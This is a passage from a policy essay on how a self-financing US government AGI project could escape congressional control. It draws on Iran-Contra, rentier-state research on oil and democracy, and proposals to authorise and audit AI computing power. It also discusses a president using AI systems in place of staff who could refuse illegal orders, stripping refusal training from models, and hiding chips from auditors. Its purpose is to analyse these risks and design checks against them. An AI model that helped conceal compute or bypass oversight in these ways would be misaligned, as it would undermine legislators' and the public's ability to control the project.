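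GAO would probably object to this, because the chips would be payment for the project's services and would add to its budget. But it might not object until long after the chips were running. The president would also need a willing ally and an emergency connected to the ally's money. Congress could block the scheme in advance by treating computing power from outside parties as income and requiring the project to report all of it.

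The Enterprise's method would be simpler and plainly illegal. The project could sell model access to a contractor at cost. The contractor could then resell it abroad for several times as much and keep the difference for purposes the White House chose. In February 1986, the Enterprise paid 37% of what it charged for missiles. At Anthropic's margins, providing model access would cost about 15% of the sale price, so the same amount of sales would leave more money to divert.

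### Secrecy and paying customers

The Enterprise depended more on secrecy than on revenue from arms sales. It received Saudi donations before any Iranian money, and could probably have kept the contras armed for a while without selling any missiles. But it could not have survived Congress finding out. If North had published the accounts, the Enterprise could not have used the $16 million, because by law the money already belonged to the US government.

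Venezuela's oil money is different because the public knew from January that the administration had it. A president with a plausible legal theory for holding revenue doesn't need to hide it and can be slow to account for it. The public saw no figures from an auditor for ten months, and by then almost all the money was gone.

An AGI project would find it hard to both sell to customers and stay secret. Customers compare prices, creditors want repayment, and outsiders can estimate sales, as the *Financial Times* did with tankers. The project also couldn't hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. It could hide how it uses its models, but it doesn't need sales for that. Congress funds much of the intelligence agencies' work through classified appropriations, which a limited number of members examine in detail. A president who mainly wanted to keep the project's purpose secret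 might prefer scrutiny by those members to dealing with a million customers.

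## Whether governments that live on non-tax revenue answer less to citizens

A president with a few billion dollars outside the budget can arm rebels, but still needs taxes to pay for almost everything else the government does. Governments need taxes much less in what political scientists call rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource or asset and tax their people little. Oil has at times supplied more than half the government revenue of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several other Arab states, and nearly all of these states have been authoritarian since independence.

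A self-financing AGI project that made enough money could put the United States in a similar position. The whole government might then depend less on its citizens, which would be a bigger problem for Congress than one independent agency.

### The rentier state argument

A rent, in this sense, is income far above the cost of producing something, such as the profit on a barrel of oil that costs $5 to pump and sells for $70. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, using it for governments that receive large rents from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book on the Arab world that developed the idea. Beblawi added that the rent goes straight to the government and that only a few people work to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it.

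An AGI project would partly fit Beblawi's description, because it would employ few people relative to its revenue, and that revenue would go to a public body. But many of its customers would be American companies, which can lobby and sue, whereas a Japanese refinery that buys Saudi oil has no say in how Saudi Arabia spends the money.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) sorts the explanations for why oil might keep rulers in power. The best known is that taxpayers want a say in how the government spends their money, and a ruler who doesn't need taxes can ignore this demand. Charles I, for example, might never have summoned Parliament in 1640 if he had had another source of revenue. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. John Waterbury, another specialist, was unconvinced, noting that harsh taxes in the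 Middle East had often provoked revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

Rulers can also use oil money to buy support by handing out jobs, contracts and cheap petrol. Businesses that depend on these favours are unlikely to organise against the government. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s, for example, seems to have helped its ruling party stay in power.

A ruler can also spend the money on repression. In the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used its oil income to build up the army and train a special presidential guard. But even well-equipped soldiers may refuse to fight. Iran's shah spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military and still lost power in 1979, when the army's commanders declared themselves neutral.

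### What Ross found in 113 countries

Ross was the first to test the argument carefully with worldwide statistics. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to check whether countries whose fuel exports made up a larger share of the economy were less democratic five years later, on a scale from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the country's earlier score.

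Dependence on oil exports lowered a country's democracy score, by about 1.5 points for a country as dependent as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and the money usually goes to private owners rather than the state.

The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people found a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

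Ross was less successful at showing how oil did this. If oil works by keeping taxes low, accounting for taxes should reduce its measured effect. It did, but only by 17%. Accounting for government spending reduced the effect by 7%, and accounting for military spending by 6%, so most of it remained unexplained. Taxes also had only a brief effect, which disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one.

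The Arabian Peninsula has a lot of oil and many monarchies, and the monarchies may have survived for reasons other than oil. When Ross treated the peninsula as a special case, the effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it was still statistically significant. He notes in a footnote that the effect was no longer significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

### Comparing a country with its own past

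That footnote became the centre of the dispute. Suppose two countries each export $5 billion of oil, which equals 25% of the first country's $20 billion economy but only 2.5% of the second's $200 billion economy. If bad government kept the first country poor, its dependence on oil is a result of bad government rather than the cause. Culture, geography and colonial history could mislead researchers in similar ways.

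In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries for as long as they could, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, to compare each country with its own past. When Venezuela is compared with its own past, traits of the country that never change can't explain the difference. Among the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose in only eight. The two rose together in 19 countries, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main calculation, which covered 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

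Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. They objected that most of those two centuries could reveal little about oil. No country produced even $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the nationalisations of the 1970s. Bernard Mommer estimated that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

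When Andersen and Ross separated the years before and after 1980, the difference was large.

| Yearly chance of a change to democracy | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with less than $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Countries with more than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Countries with more than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

A country with a 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year has a 56% chance of doing so at some point in 22 years, compared with 15% if the yearly chance is 0.74%. After 1980, oil producers mostly missed a wave of democratisation that reached other countries. Only the largest producers became much less likely to democratise than they had been before.

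This is why comparing a country only with its own past can mislead. Suppose the average democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 in oil states and from 35 to 65 in other countries. The oil states have become more democratic, but they might have improved much more without oil. Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with their neighbours in some tests. Andersen and Ross repeated these tests, allowing oil's effect to differ before and after 1980. They found a negative effect on democracy after that year, which was statistically significant in three of the four tests.

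Andersen and Ross's estimates depend a good deal on where they put the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Both figures probably understate the effect on autocracies, because they also cover democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average. They also admit that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Oil prices soared in the same decade, and the democratic wave might have missed the Middle East for reasons unrelated to oil.

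If the argument about nationalisation is right, who owns the AI business matters a lot. A government that taxes private AI companies gets part of their profits, as oil states did before the 1970s, while a government that owns an AGI project could get nearly all of the project's profits.

### When the oil declines or the tax collector arrives

If oil keeps autocrats in power, countries should become more democratic as their oil runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries were becoming more democratic anyway, so the paper also compared each country with the general trend among oil producers. By that comparison, countries were about 9 points higher on a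 100-point democracy scale 15 years after their peak, and those that peaked after 1980 were about 13 points higher.

The order of events also fits the rentier argument. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of the country's economic output ten years later. Protests for democracy increased, and elections became more competitive. Repression stayed about the same for the first decade and then fell.

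This is some of the best evidence that oil income itself matters, because it comes from following the same countries over time, as Haber and Menaldo wanted, and shows no sign of change before the peak. But political turmoil can also cut oil production, so in some countries politics may have caused the peak. Andersen and colleagues think such coincidences are unlikely to explain the result. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

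An experiment can separate the effect of taxes from everything else that happens in a country. In 2016 the government of a province in the Democratic Republic of Congo sent tax collectors door to door in Kananga, a city where almost nobody had paid property tax. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit first. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) found that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part typically cost them about a day's household income in travel and lost time.

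In Weigel's experiment, people who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who didn't. Being registered as a taxpayer seemed to matter more, and many people at the meetings said they would pay once the government did something about erosion or bad roads. They were bargaining, much as Parliament did with Charles I. But Weigel measured whether people made demands, and a government can ignore demands. The experiment added a tax where there had been almost none, so it may not show how much interest in politics Americans would lose if they stopped paying income tax after decades.

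A laboratory experiment, *Accountability and taxation*, helps explain why taxes might have this effect. People demanded more accountability for public money when they had both earned it by working and held it before the government took it. A firm that paid an AGI project for its services would meet both conditions, but the firm's own customers would not, since they would pay slightly more for insurance or groceries without knowing why. A state monopoly on AI could therefore collect a lot of money from the public and provoke fewer complaints than an income tax.

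### Democracies that found oil late

After hundreds more studies, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, still see no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but they agree that large amounts of it stabilise authoritarian rule. The evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, which is the possibility an American AGI project would raise.

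Ross found no visible harm to democracy from oil in Norway, Britain or the United States. When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, its governments had answered to parliament for 85 years, and women had been able to vote in national elections since 1913. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found a link between oil and less democracy, but only when they did not account for the institutions a country already had. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that oil had not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began pumping it in 2019, though a few years is not long enough to be sure.

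Norway also still charges some of the world's highest taxes and saves most of its oil income, so its government needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Its example is reassuring about a democracy that receives a lot of money from a resource, but Norway has never lived on that money, so it is less reassuring about a democracy that does.

Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez took office, and oil income later helped him and his successor weaken the legislature. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman, 2010) argues that fears about oil were exaggerated, because even a big increase in oil income has little political effect in a country that already has an oil industry. Russia has become far more authoritarian since then, but it has also fought wars and had the same ruler for most of that time, so its history can't show that oil was to blame.

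### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier argument to AI that can do people's jobs. Governments and companies now pay for schools, roads and health care partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, Drago and Laine argue, powerful people would get little in return for this spending and would stop investing in everyone else. They compare this to states whose rulers neglect the population because the money comes from oil.

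But many oil states spend generously on their people. Ross describes governments that used oil money for education and health care while giving citizens little political power. Their experience supports a somewhat different worry, that people might keep receiving money but lose any say over how much they get or who decides.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the whole scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* implausible, saying it assumes that AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, and that a few owners then stay in control with AI systems of about equal strength. The commenter also objected to the comparison of Norway with Congo, since the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Both objections are reasonable, but the first is strongest against predictions of a lasting new order. Even a few years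 in which the government didn't need most people's work could be enough for it to change election laws or take control of the courts.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could gradually replace people in all of these roles, even if no AI system seized power and no politician planned a coup. Each replacement might make sense at the time because the AI would be cheaper or better. Citizens could still vote, but they would have little tax revenue, work or military service to withhold from a government that ignored them.

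The evidence from oil states could underestimate the danger from AI, because it comes from countries where rulers still depended on people for many things besides taxes. The shah of Iran had oil money, but he still needed soldiers who would fire on crowds and oil workers who would turn up, and in late 1978 the oil workers went on strike. If AI systems ran the police and the power stations, a ruler might not need either group.

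People can have political power without being economically useful. Retired Americans pay less tax than workers and receive far more from the government, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Retired people get this power from elections, which would still exist just after AGI arrived. Citizens could also use AI to monitor the government and organise against it. But retired people vote in a country that also needs its workers, so their success doesn't show what would happen if the government needed nobody. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. This seems fair for a country with strong courts and regular elections, but too optimistic for one without them.

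### How large an AGI surplus would have to be

The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 budget year. To see how much it would depend on an AGI project, we can divide the project's surplus by all federal income:

surplus ÷ (taxes and other existing revenue + surplus)

The surplus is the right figure because money the project spends on chips can't also pay for pensions or the army. A monopoly with all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's present customers might have a surplus of $14 billion to $32 billion a year, at most 30% of its sales, before paying for capital.

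AI could also reduce the government's other income. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in about $4.4 trillion of the $5.2 trillion. If AI replaced so many workers that these taxes fell by half, existing revenue would drop to $3 trillion. The table uses both totals.

| AGI surplus per year | Share of federal income at today's tax receipts | Share if income and payroll taxes fall by half |
|---|---|---|
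| $25 billion | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| $300 billion | 5% | 9% |
| $750 billion | 13% | 20% |
| $1.3 trillion | 20% | 30% |
| $3 trillion | 37% | 50% |

In the first row, the problem is one agency's independence. A $25 billion surplus is about the size of NASA's budget, so the project could do a great deal without asking Congress for money, but the government would still need taxpayers as much as it does now.

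A project that sold $1 trillion of access a year and kept 30% would have an annual surplus of $300 billion. The government would still get about 95% of its income from other sources, but a president who controlled the surplus would have a sum equal to a third of the defence budget.

Heller and Mihalyi use the 20% threshold to identify countries that depend on their national oil companies. At today's tax receipts, a project that kept 30% of its sales would need about $4.3 trillion in annual sales to reach that threshold, roughly 40 times the current combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. If income and payroll tax receipts fell by half, $2.5 trillion would be enough. A government could therefore become dependent on AI income partly because its other revenue fell, even if the project grew more slowly than expected.

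Even the $1.3 trillion surplus would not let the government stop taxing people. The government spent about $1.8 trillion more than it collected in 2025, so it would still have to borrow about $500 billion after putting the whole surplus towards that gap.

Replacing taxes would take trillions of dollars, but the other parts of the rentier argument require much less. A $1,000 cheque for every American would cost about $340 billion, and the FBI costs about $11 billion a year. A project with only today's customers couldn't replace the income tax, but it could pay for another agency the size of the FBI. To spend the money that way, a president would need legal permission, or a Congress and courts that wouldn't intervene.

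Congress would probably have to cut taxes before the government came to depend mainly on AI income. The cuts would be easy to pass, since few voters object to paying less, but much harder to reverse. A later Congress that wanted the government to depend on taxpayers again would have to raise taxes on people who had got used to not paying them.

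## What an AGI project could do without money

Congress controls most agencies partly by deciding how many people they can pay. A regulator that can't afford lawyers can't ask them to work for free, because the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies. But an AGI project would own systems that can write software and draft contracts without a salary. The law would probably treat these systems as equipment rather than volunteers.

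The project would still need computing power for this work, but it could take that from its own data centres without paying anyone.

### What a fifth of the chips is worth

Suppose the project owns one million AI chips and rents them all out. The going rate for an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip that dates from 2022, was $2.74 in mid-October, according to an index of actual rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so the project would earn:

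1,000,000 × 8,760 × $2.74 = $24.0 billion

If the project keeps a fifth of the chips for its own research, it gives up $4.8 billion a year in rent. An outside developer would have to pay that much for the same computing power, but the project's accounts would show lower rental income instead of a payment. They would also show an electricity bill of perhaps $160 million a year for the reserved chips, if each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts with cooling and power costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

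Even a project that wanted to report the value honestly would have to choose a price. At that week's median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, the same chips would be worth $6.2 billion. If weak demand would otherwise have left the chips idle, they might be worth very little.

An AGI project could use its own chips even under the strictest of the legal arrangements for selling model access. An ordinary agency has to hand any rent from its chips to the Treasury, but it can use them itself as long as Congress funded them for that kind of work. The rule gives the agency a reason to do so, since it would keep the research but not the rent.

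A project that already had its chips could also survive for a while after Congress stopped funding it. Electricity for all one million chips would cost about $800 million a year, which the project could cover by renting out one chip in thirty if it had standing authority to keep the income. It would need more money for staff and repairs. Within about five years it would need new chips, and rivals with newer ones would probably overtake it long before then.

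### How much of its own research AI can do

Whether the project could replace much of its staff is less certain. In October 2026 Google's AI lab, DeepMind, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

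Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because AI can help a lot without making overall progress faster than before. But a company may also have reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview.

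Anthropic seems to be further along. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's September statement that its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

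*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on such agents. At $2.74 an hour, that amount would rent about 350 chips around the clock, so the project's reserved fifth could support roughly 570 researchers working this way.

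These abilities are improving quickly. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person when a model succeeds on half of its attempts at it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, within a year.

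But succeeding half the time isn't good enough for work that nobody checks, and much of an agency's work is hard to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It's easy to reject a program that fails a test, but a badly drafted contract might look fine until somebody sues over it. So the project would probably need fewer programmers well before it could do without lawyers and managers.

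More labour also doesn't produce research at the same rate, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

rate of new ideas = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, four times as much labour only doubles the rate. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be getting about ten times as much done as they would without AI. If METR's lowest estimate is right, the figure is much smaller.

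Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. By that comparison, a project that Congress reviewed once a year would do ten years of thinking between votes. But it could run only one year of experiments, so it would depend more on its chips as its labour became cheaper.

### When departments need the project

The project could also become hard to cut, even if its managers never threatened anyone, because other parts of the government needed it. Suppose the Social Security Administration used the project's models to process disability claims. The House could still end the project's funding with 218 votes, but claims would then pile up and members would hear from angry constituents within days.

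In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft taking astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Officials who reviewed the company's contracts reportedly found that most were too important to cancel.

Congress could reduce this dependence by requiring departments to keep a second supplier ready. That would be fairly cheap while private developers sell models of similar quality, but impossible if the project had a monopoly. Congress could also keep paying to run existing models while refusing to pay for new ones. Running models costs less than developing them, as Anthropic's accounts show. Departments would keep the models they used every day, at least until those became outdated, and the project would lose the money for its next training run.

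Legislators may also come to depend on the project. If GAO, which conducts audits for Congress, used the project's models to audit the project, it would be relying on the body it was supposed to check, so it should use another developer's models.

### Orders that need fewer people

Some people worry less about the money a government would save by replacing staff with AI systems than about losing staff who can refuse orders. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. A president with AI systems that could select and audit taxpayers might not need someone like Walters to agree.

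An illegal order is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose each employee who learns of the order has a 5% chance of exposing it. If it needs a hundred people, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If it needs five, the chance is only 23%, and it would be lower still if the president picked the five for their loyalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people across a whole society could, without anyone planning it, lose the influence they have because their work is needed. Someone could deliberately bring about the same loss inside a single project.

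One reply is that developers can train the models to refuse illegal orders. A model that refused reliably might be a better safeguard than a frightened official. But whoever controls the training could remove this safeguard from every copy at once, whereas Nixon would have had to replace officials one by one. The safeguard would help only if people outside the president's control could inspect the training and test the models.

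Another objection is that staff refusals aren't always good. The managers of Venezuela's oil company stopped work to force out an elected president. A president is entitled to have lawful orders carried out, and AI could make it harder for officials to block policies that voters chose. AI systems also leave records, and if the five people couldn't delete them, an inspector might learn more from the records than from many nervous witnesses.

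On current evidence, a president couldn't run an AGI project with five people. If people still have to help with most code changes, a walkout would stop much of the work. The police, courts and army don't work for the project either. The danger is greater for jobs done entirely on computers, such as surveillance and tax audits, and it will probably grow as models get better at working alone.

### What the project would still need from outside

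A law can restrict any of the chips, electricity, land, cooling and repair staff that an AGI project needs. The project can't make its own chips. Nvidia and a few other companies design them, and most are made in Taiwan. Running one million H100 chips would take about 1.3 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The president already controls some of the resources an AGI project would need. The executive branch manages a great deal of federal land, including military bases with room for data centres. The president also chooses the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which decides where much of the region's new power goes. Presidents have broad authority over security clearances, so one who favoured the project could approve its staff quickly and keep sceptical officials in other agencies out. Limits on the number of employees would constrain the project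 less as AI did more of their work.

Chips are the best input for Congress to control. They are expensive, come from few suppliers and need replacing every few years. If Cotra is right, research also depends on them more as labour gets cheaper. Congress could require specific approval for any chips the project acquires, including gifts from allies.

### Authorising computing power as well as money

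Congress could authorise computing power as it does money, by setting an amount, a purpose and an end date. One million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A law might let the project use 2 billion of those hours for developing new models, 5 billion for customers and government departments, and 1 billion for safety research, with all three allowances ending on September 30. The project would have to ask Congress before using more hours or using them for other purposes.

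The closest existing idea comes from people who want to slow down private AI companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a July 2026 open letter, to support work on tools for pacing AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift computing power away from making models more capable. It estimates that limiting research on model capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year.

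The table applies the shares in their worked example to one million chips, valued at $2.74 an hour.

| Use | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 64% ($15.4 billion) | 19% ($4.6 billion) |
| Serving customers | 19% ($4.6 billion) | 51% ($12.2 billion) |
| Systems that screen for misuse | 4% ($1.0 billion) | 11% ($2.6 billion) |
| Safety and other research | 4% ($1.0 billion) | 11% ($2.6 billion) |
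| Idle | 7% ($1.7 billion) | 7% ($1.7 billion) |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. In a self-financing project, the shift in the second row would free 320,000 chips for customers, which would bring in at least $7.7 billion a year at rental prices if the project could find buyers. A limit on research computing alone could therefore leave the project with more money that Congress hadn't voted on, so Congress would need to limit that money too.

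Measuring computing power is harder than measuring money. A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so the law would need a way to convert between them. Better software also lets the same chip do more each year. Inflation tightened TVA's debt ceiling over time, but a ceiling in chip-hours would loosen unless Congress kept lowering it.

The purpose of a calculation can also be unclear. Suppose the Defense Department buys access to a model, uses it to design a better training method, and gives that method to the project. The records would show that the chips served a customer, although they were used for the project's research. Answers written for customers can become training data for the next model.

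On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log each job with the chips and model it used, the data involved and the person who ran it. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6%, but only with extra measures against cheating, and nobody has tried such a system at this scale. On one million chips, a 6% error would leave $1.4 billion of computing a year unaccounted for.

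The project might also have chips that it doesn't report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that unreported chips would undermine almost any limit on AI research, including limits that don't mention chips. This would be a particular risk with a government project, which could classify some of its data centres. Congress would need auditors with security clearances and the right to visit every site.

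Instead of counting chip-hours, Congress could require the project to use only older models for its own research, such as those at least six months old. This would directly limit how much labour the project could replace. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate limits on computing power as similar or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. An age limit is easier to explain to Congress, but enforcing it would still require good records of what every chip was doing.

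Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that people who want to pace AI haven't settled what this means or how to enforce it. A yearly authorisation would avoid part of this problem, because Congress would only have to decide what one public body could do with its chips for the next twelve months, rather than agree on the right speed for AI in general. But members would still have to define research, and the project's staff would know far more about it than they would.

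Congress would also have to decide what happens if it misses the deadline. Unlike money in an account, chip time that goes unused during a shutdown is lost. Leaving a million chips idle would waste about $66 million a day, or $2.8 billion over a shutdown as long as the one in 2025, and the project's supporters would use that figure to demand a quick renewal. The law could instead let the project keep serving departments and customers after the deadline and stop only the work on new models.

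## Rules for who receives the surplus

Even if Congress limited the project's chip-hours, it would still have to decide who gets the surplus. If the project took in $80 billion in a year and spent $60 billion on running costs, debt service and approved investment, the surplus would be $20 billion.

Managers can always propose another training run, so any rule for sharing the surplus needs someone outside the project to approve investment first. Congress could do this by setting a yearly limit on spending for chips, data centres and training, with audits to stop managers from recording investment as running costs.

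### Paying everything in, or keeping a fixed share

The simplest rule sends the whole surplus to the Treasury, and the project asks Congress for next year's money like any other agency. This gives Congress the most power, because it still votes on the project's budget every year, however much the project earns. Managers gain nothing from a larger surplus unless Congress rewards them for it, so they would be tempted to spend the money before anyone could count it as surplus. The rule could also fail if a hostile House closed a project that was easily paying for itself.

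A retention formula gives managers a reason to sell more. If the project keeps 30% of a $20 billion surplus, it gets $6 billion without a vote and the Treasury gets $14 billion. But the formula gives managers only a weak reason to be careful about spending. If they waste $1 billion, the project loses $300 million and the Treasury loses $700 million. Letting the project keep more would make managers more careful, but would also leave them with more money that the legislature hadn't voted on.

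A flat percentage can also become too generous. If the surplus grew to $200 billion, the project would keep $60 billion a year. Congress could instead let it keep 50% of the first $5 billion, 25% of the next $10 billion and 10% of anything above that. The project would then keep $5.5 billion of a $20 billion surplus and $23.5 billion of a $200 billion one. But at the 10% rate, $1 billion of waste would cost the project only $100 million, so outside approval of its spending would matter even more.

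### Income that waits for a vote

Congress could also put the $20 billion in an account reserved for the project and decide each year how much to release. Managers would have a reason to earn more, since a large balance makes a large request easier to defend, though either chamber could still refuse it.

The money can also sit unspent for decades. From 1983 the customers of American nuclear power plants paid a fee towards a permanent site for radioactive waste. Congress later stopped funding the planned site in Nevada, and the account grew to more than $40 billion. A federal appeals court eventually made the government stop charging the fee. An AI project's customers would probably leave much sooner if their payments didn't improve the models.

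Norway applies a similar rule to its oil income. Under the *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the state adds up its oil taxes, its income from the fields it partly owns and its dividends from the oil company Equinor. It subtracts what it spent on its share of the fields and puts the rest in a fund. Except in a few emergencies, money can leave the fund only for the national budget, and only if parliament votes for it.

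Norway's fund has to invest abroad and can't take on obligations of its own, so a minister can't use it to pay for a railway directly, as Hugo Chávez could with Fonden. The government also can't borrow to cover its budget while the fund has money, because otherwise it could claim to be saving while running up debt.

The fund held about 21,300 billion kroner at the end of 2025, or roughly $2 trillion, according to Norsk Petroleum's *Management of revenues*. Most of that came from investment returns. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to withdraw only the expected return after inflation, currently about 3% a year. The guideline isn't in the act, so parliament could take more by an ordinary vote. It has mostly kept to the guideline, and the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund at 2.7% of its value in 2026.

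But 2.7% of such a large fund is a lot of money. The government originally planned to cover 26.8% of 2026 budget spending from the fund, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Norway therefore depends on its oil wealth more than its high taxes might suggest, although parliament decides how to spend the money.

Parties in parliament bargain over that decision. In December 2025 a dispute over the 2026 budget nearly brought down the Labour government, which needed the votes of four left-wing parties (Solsvik and Fouche, *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall*, 2025). For 2027 the government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner of oil money (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). The budget deal that followed on November 25 added another 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026), so parliament's control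 over the money doesn't necessarily reduce spending.

The United States could copy Norway's legislative vote on spending from the fund more easily than it could copy Norway's saving. If it put $20 billion in such a fund and followed the 3% guideline, Congress could spend $600 million a year. But the federal government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in 2025. Under a ban on borrowing like Norway's, it would have to empty the fund at once, and the $20 billion would cover about four days of the deficit.

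### Authority that ends on a fixed date

Congress could let the project spend its whole surplus for a limited period, such as three years. During that period, a president who controlled the managers would have a lot of influence over the money. When it ended, either chamber could stop the arrangement by not renewing it. Managers would have a strong incentive to sign long contracts before the deadline, so the law would need to forbid commitments that extend past it.

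The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, pays most of its costs from fees but needs Congress to renew its authority. In 2015 the chairman of a House committee opposed the bank and wouldn't bring a renewal to a vote. The bank's authority ran out at the end of June, and for five months it could manage its old loans but not make new ones. In October its supporters used a rare procedure to bypass the chairman, and the House voted 313 to 118 for renewal.

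For several months, one chairman had more power over the bank than a large majority of the House. Even after the renewal, senators held up nominations to the bank's board, so it lacked a quorum and couldn't approve deals above $10 million until 2019.

Deadlines can also fail because renewal becomes routine. An AGI project that many departments relied on might get extensions as easily as the military's cover businesses have.

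### Alaska's yearly payments

Alaska protects part of its oil money from its governor and legislature. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund, whose principal the legislature can't spend. The legislature can spend the investment earnings, and since 1982 the state has paid part of them to residents.

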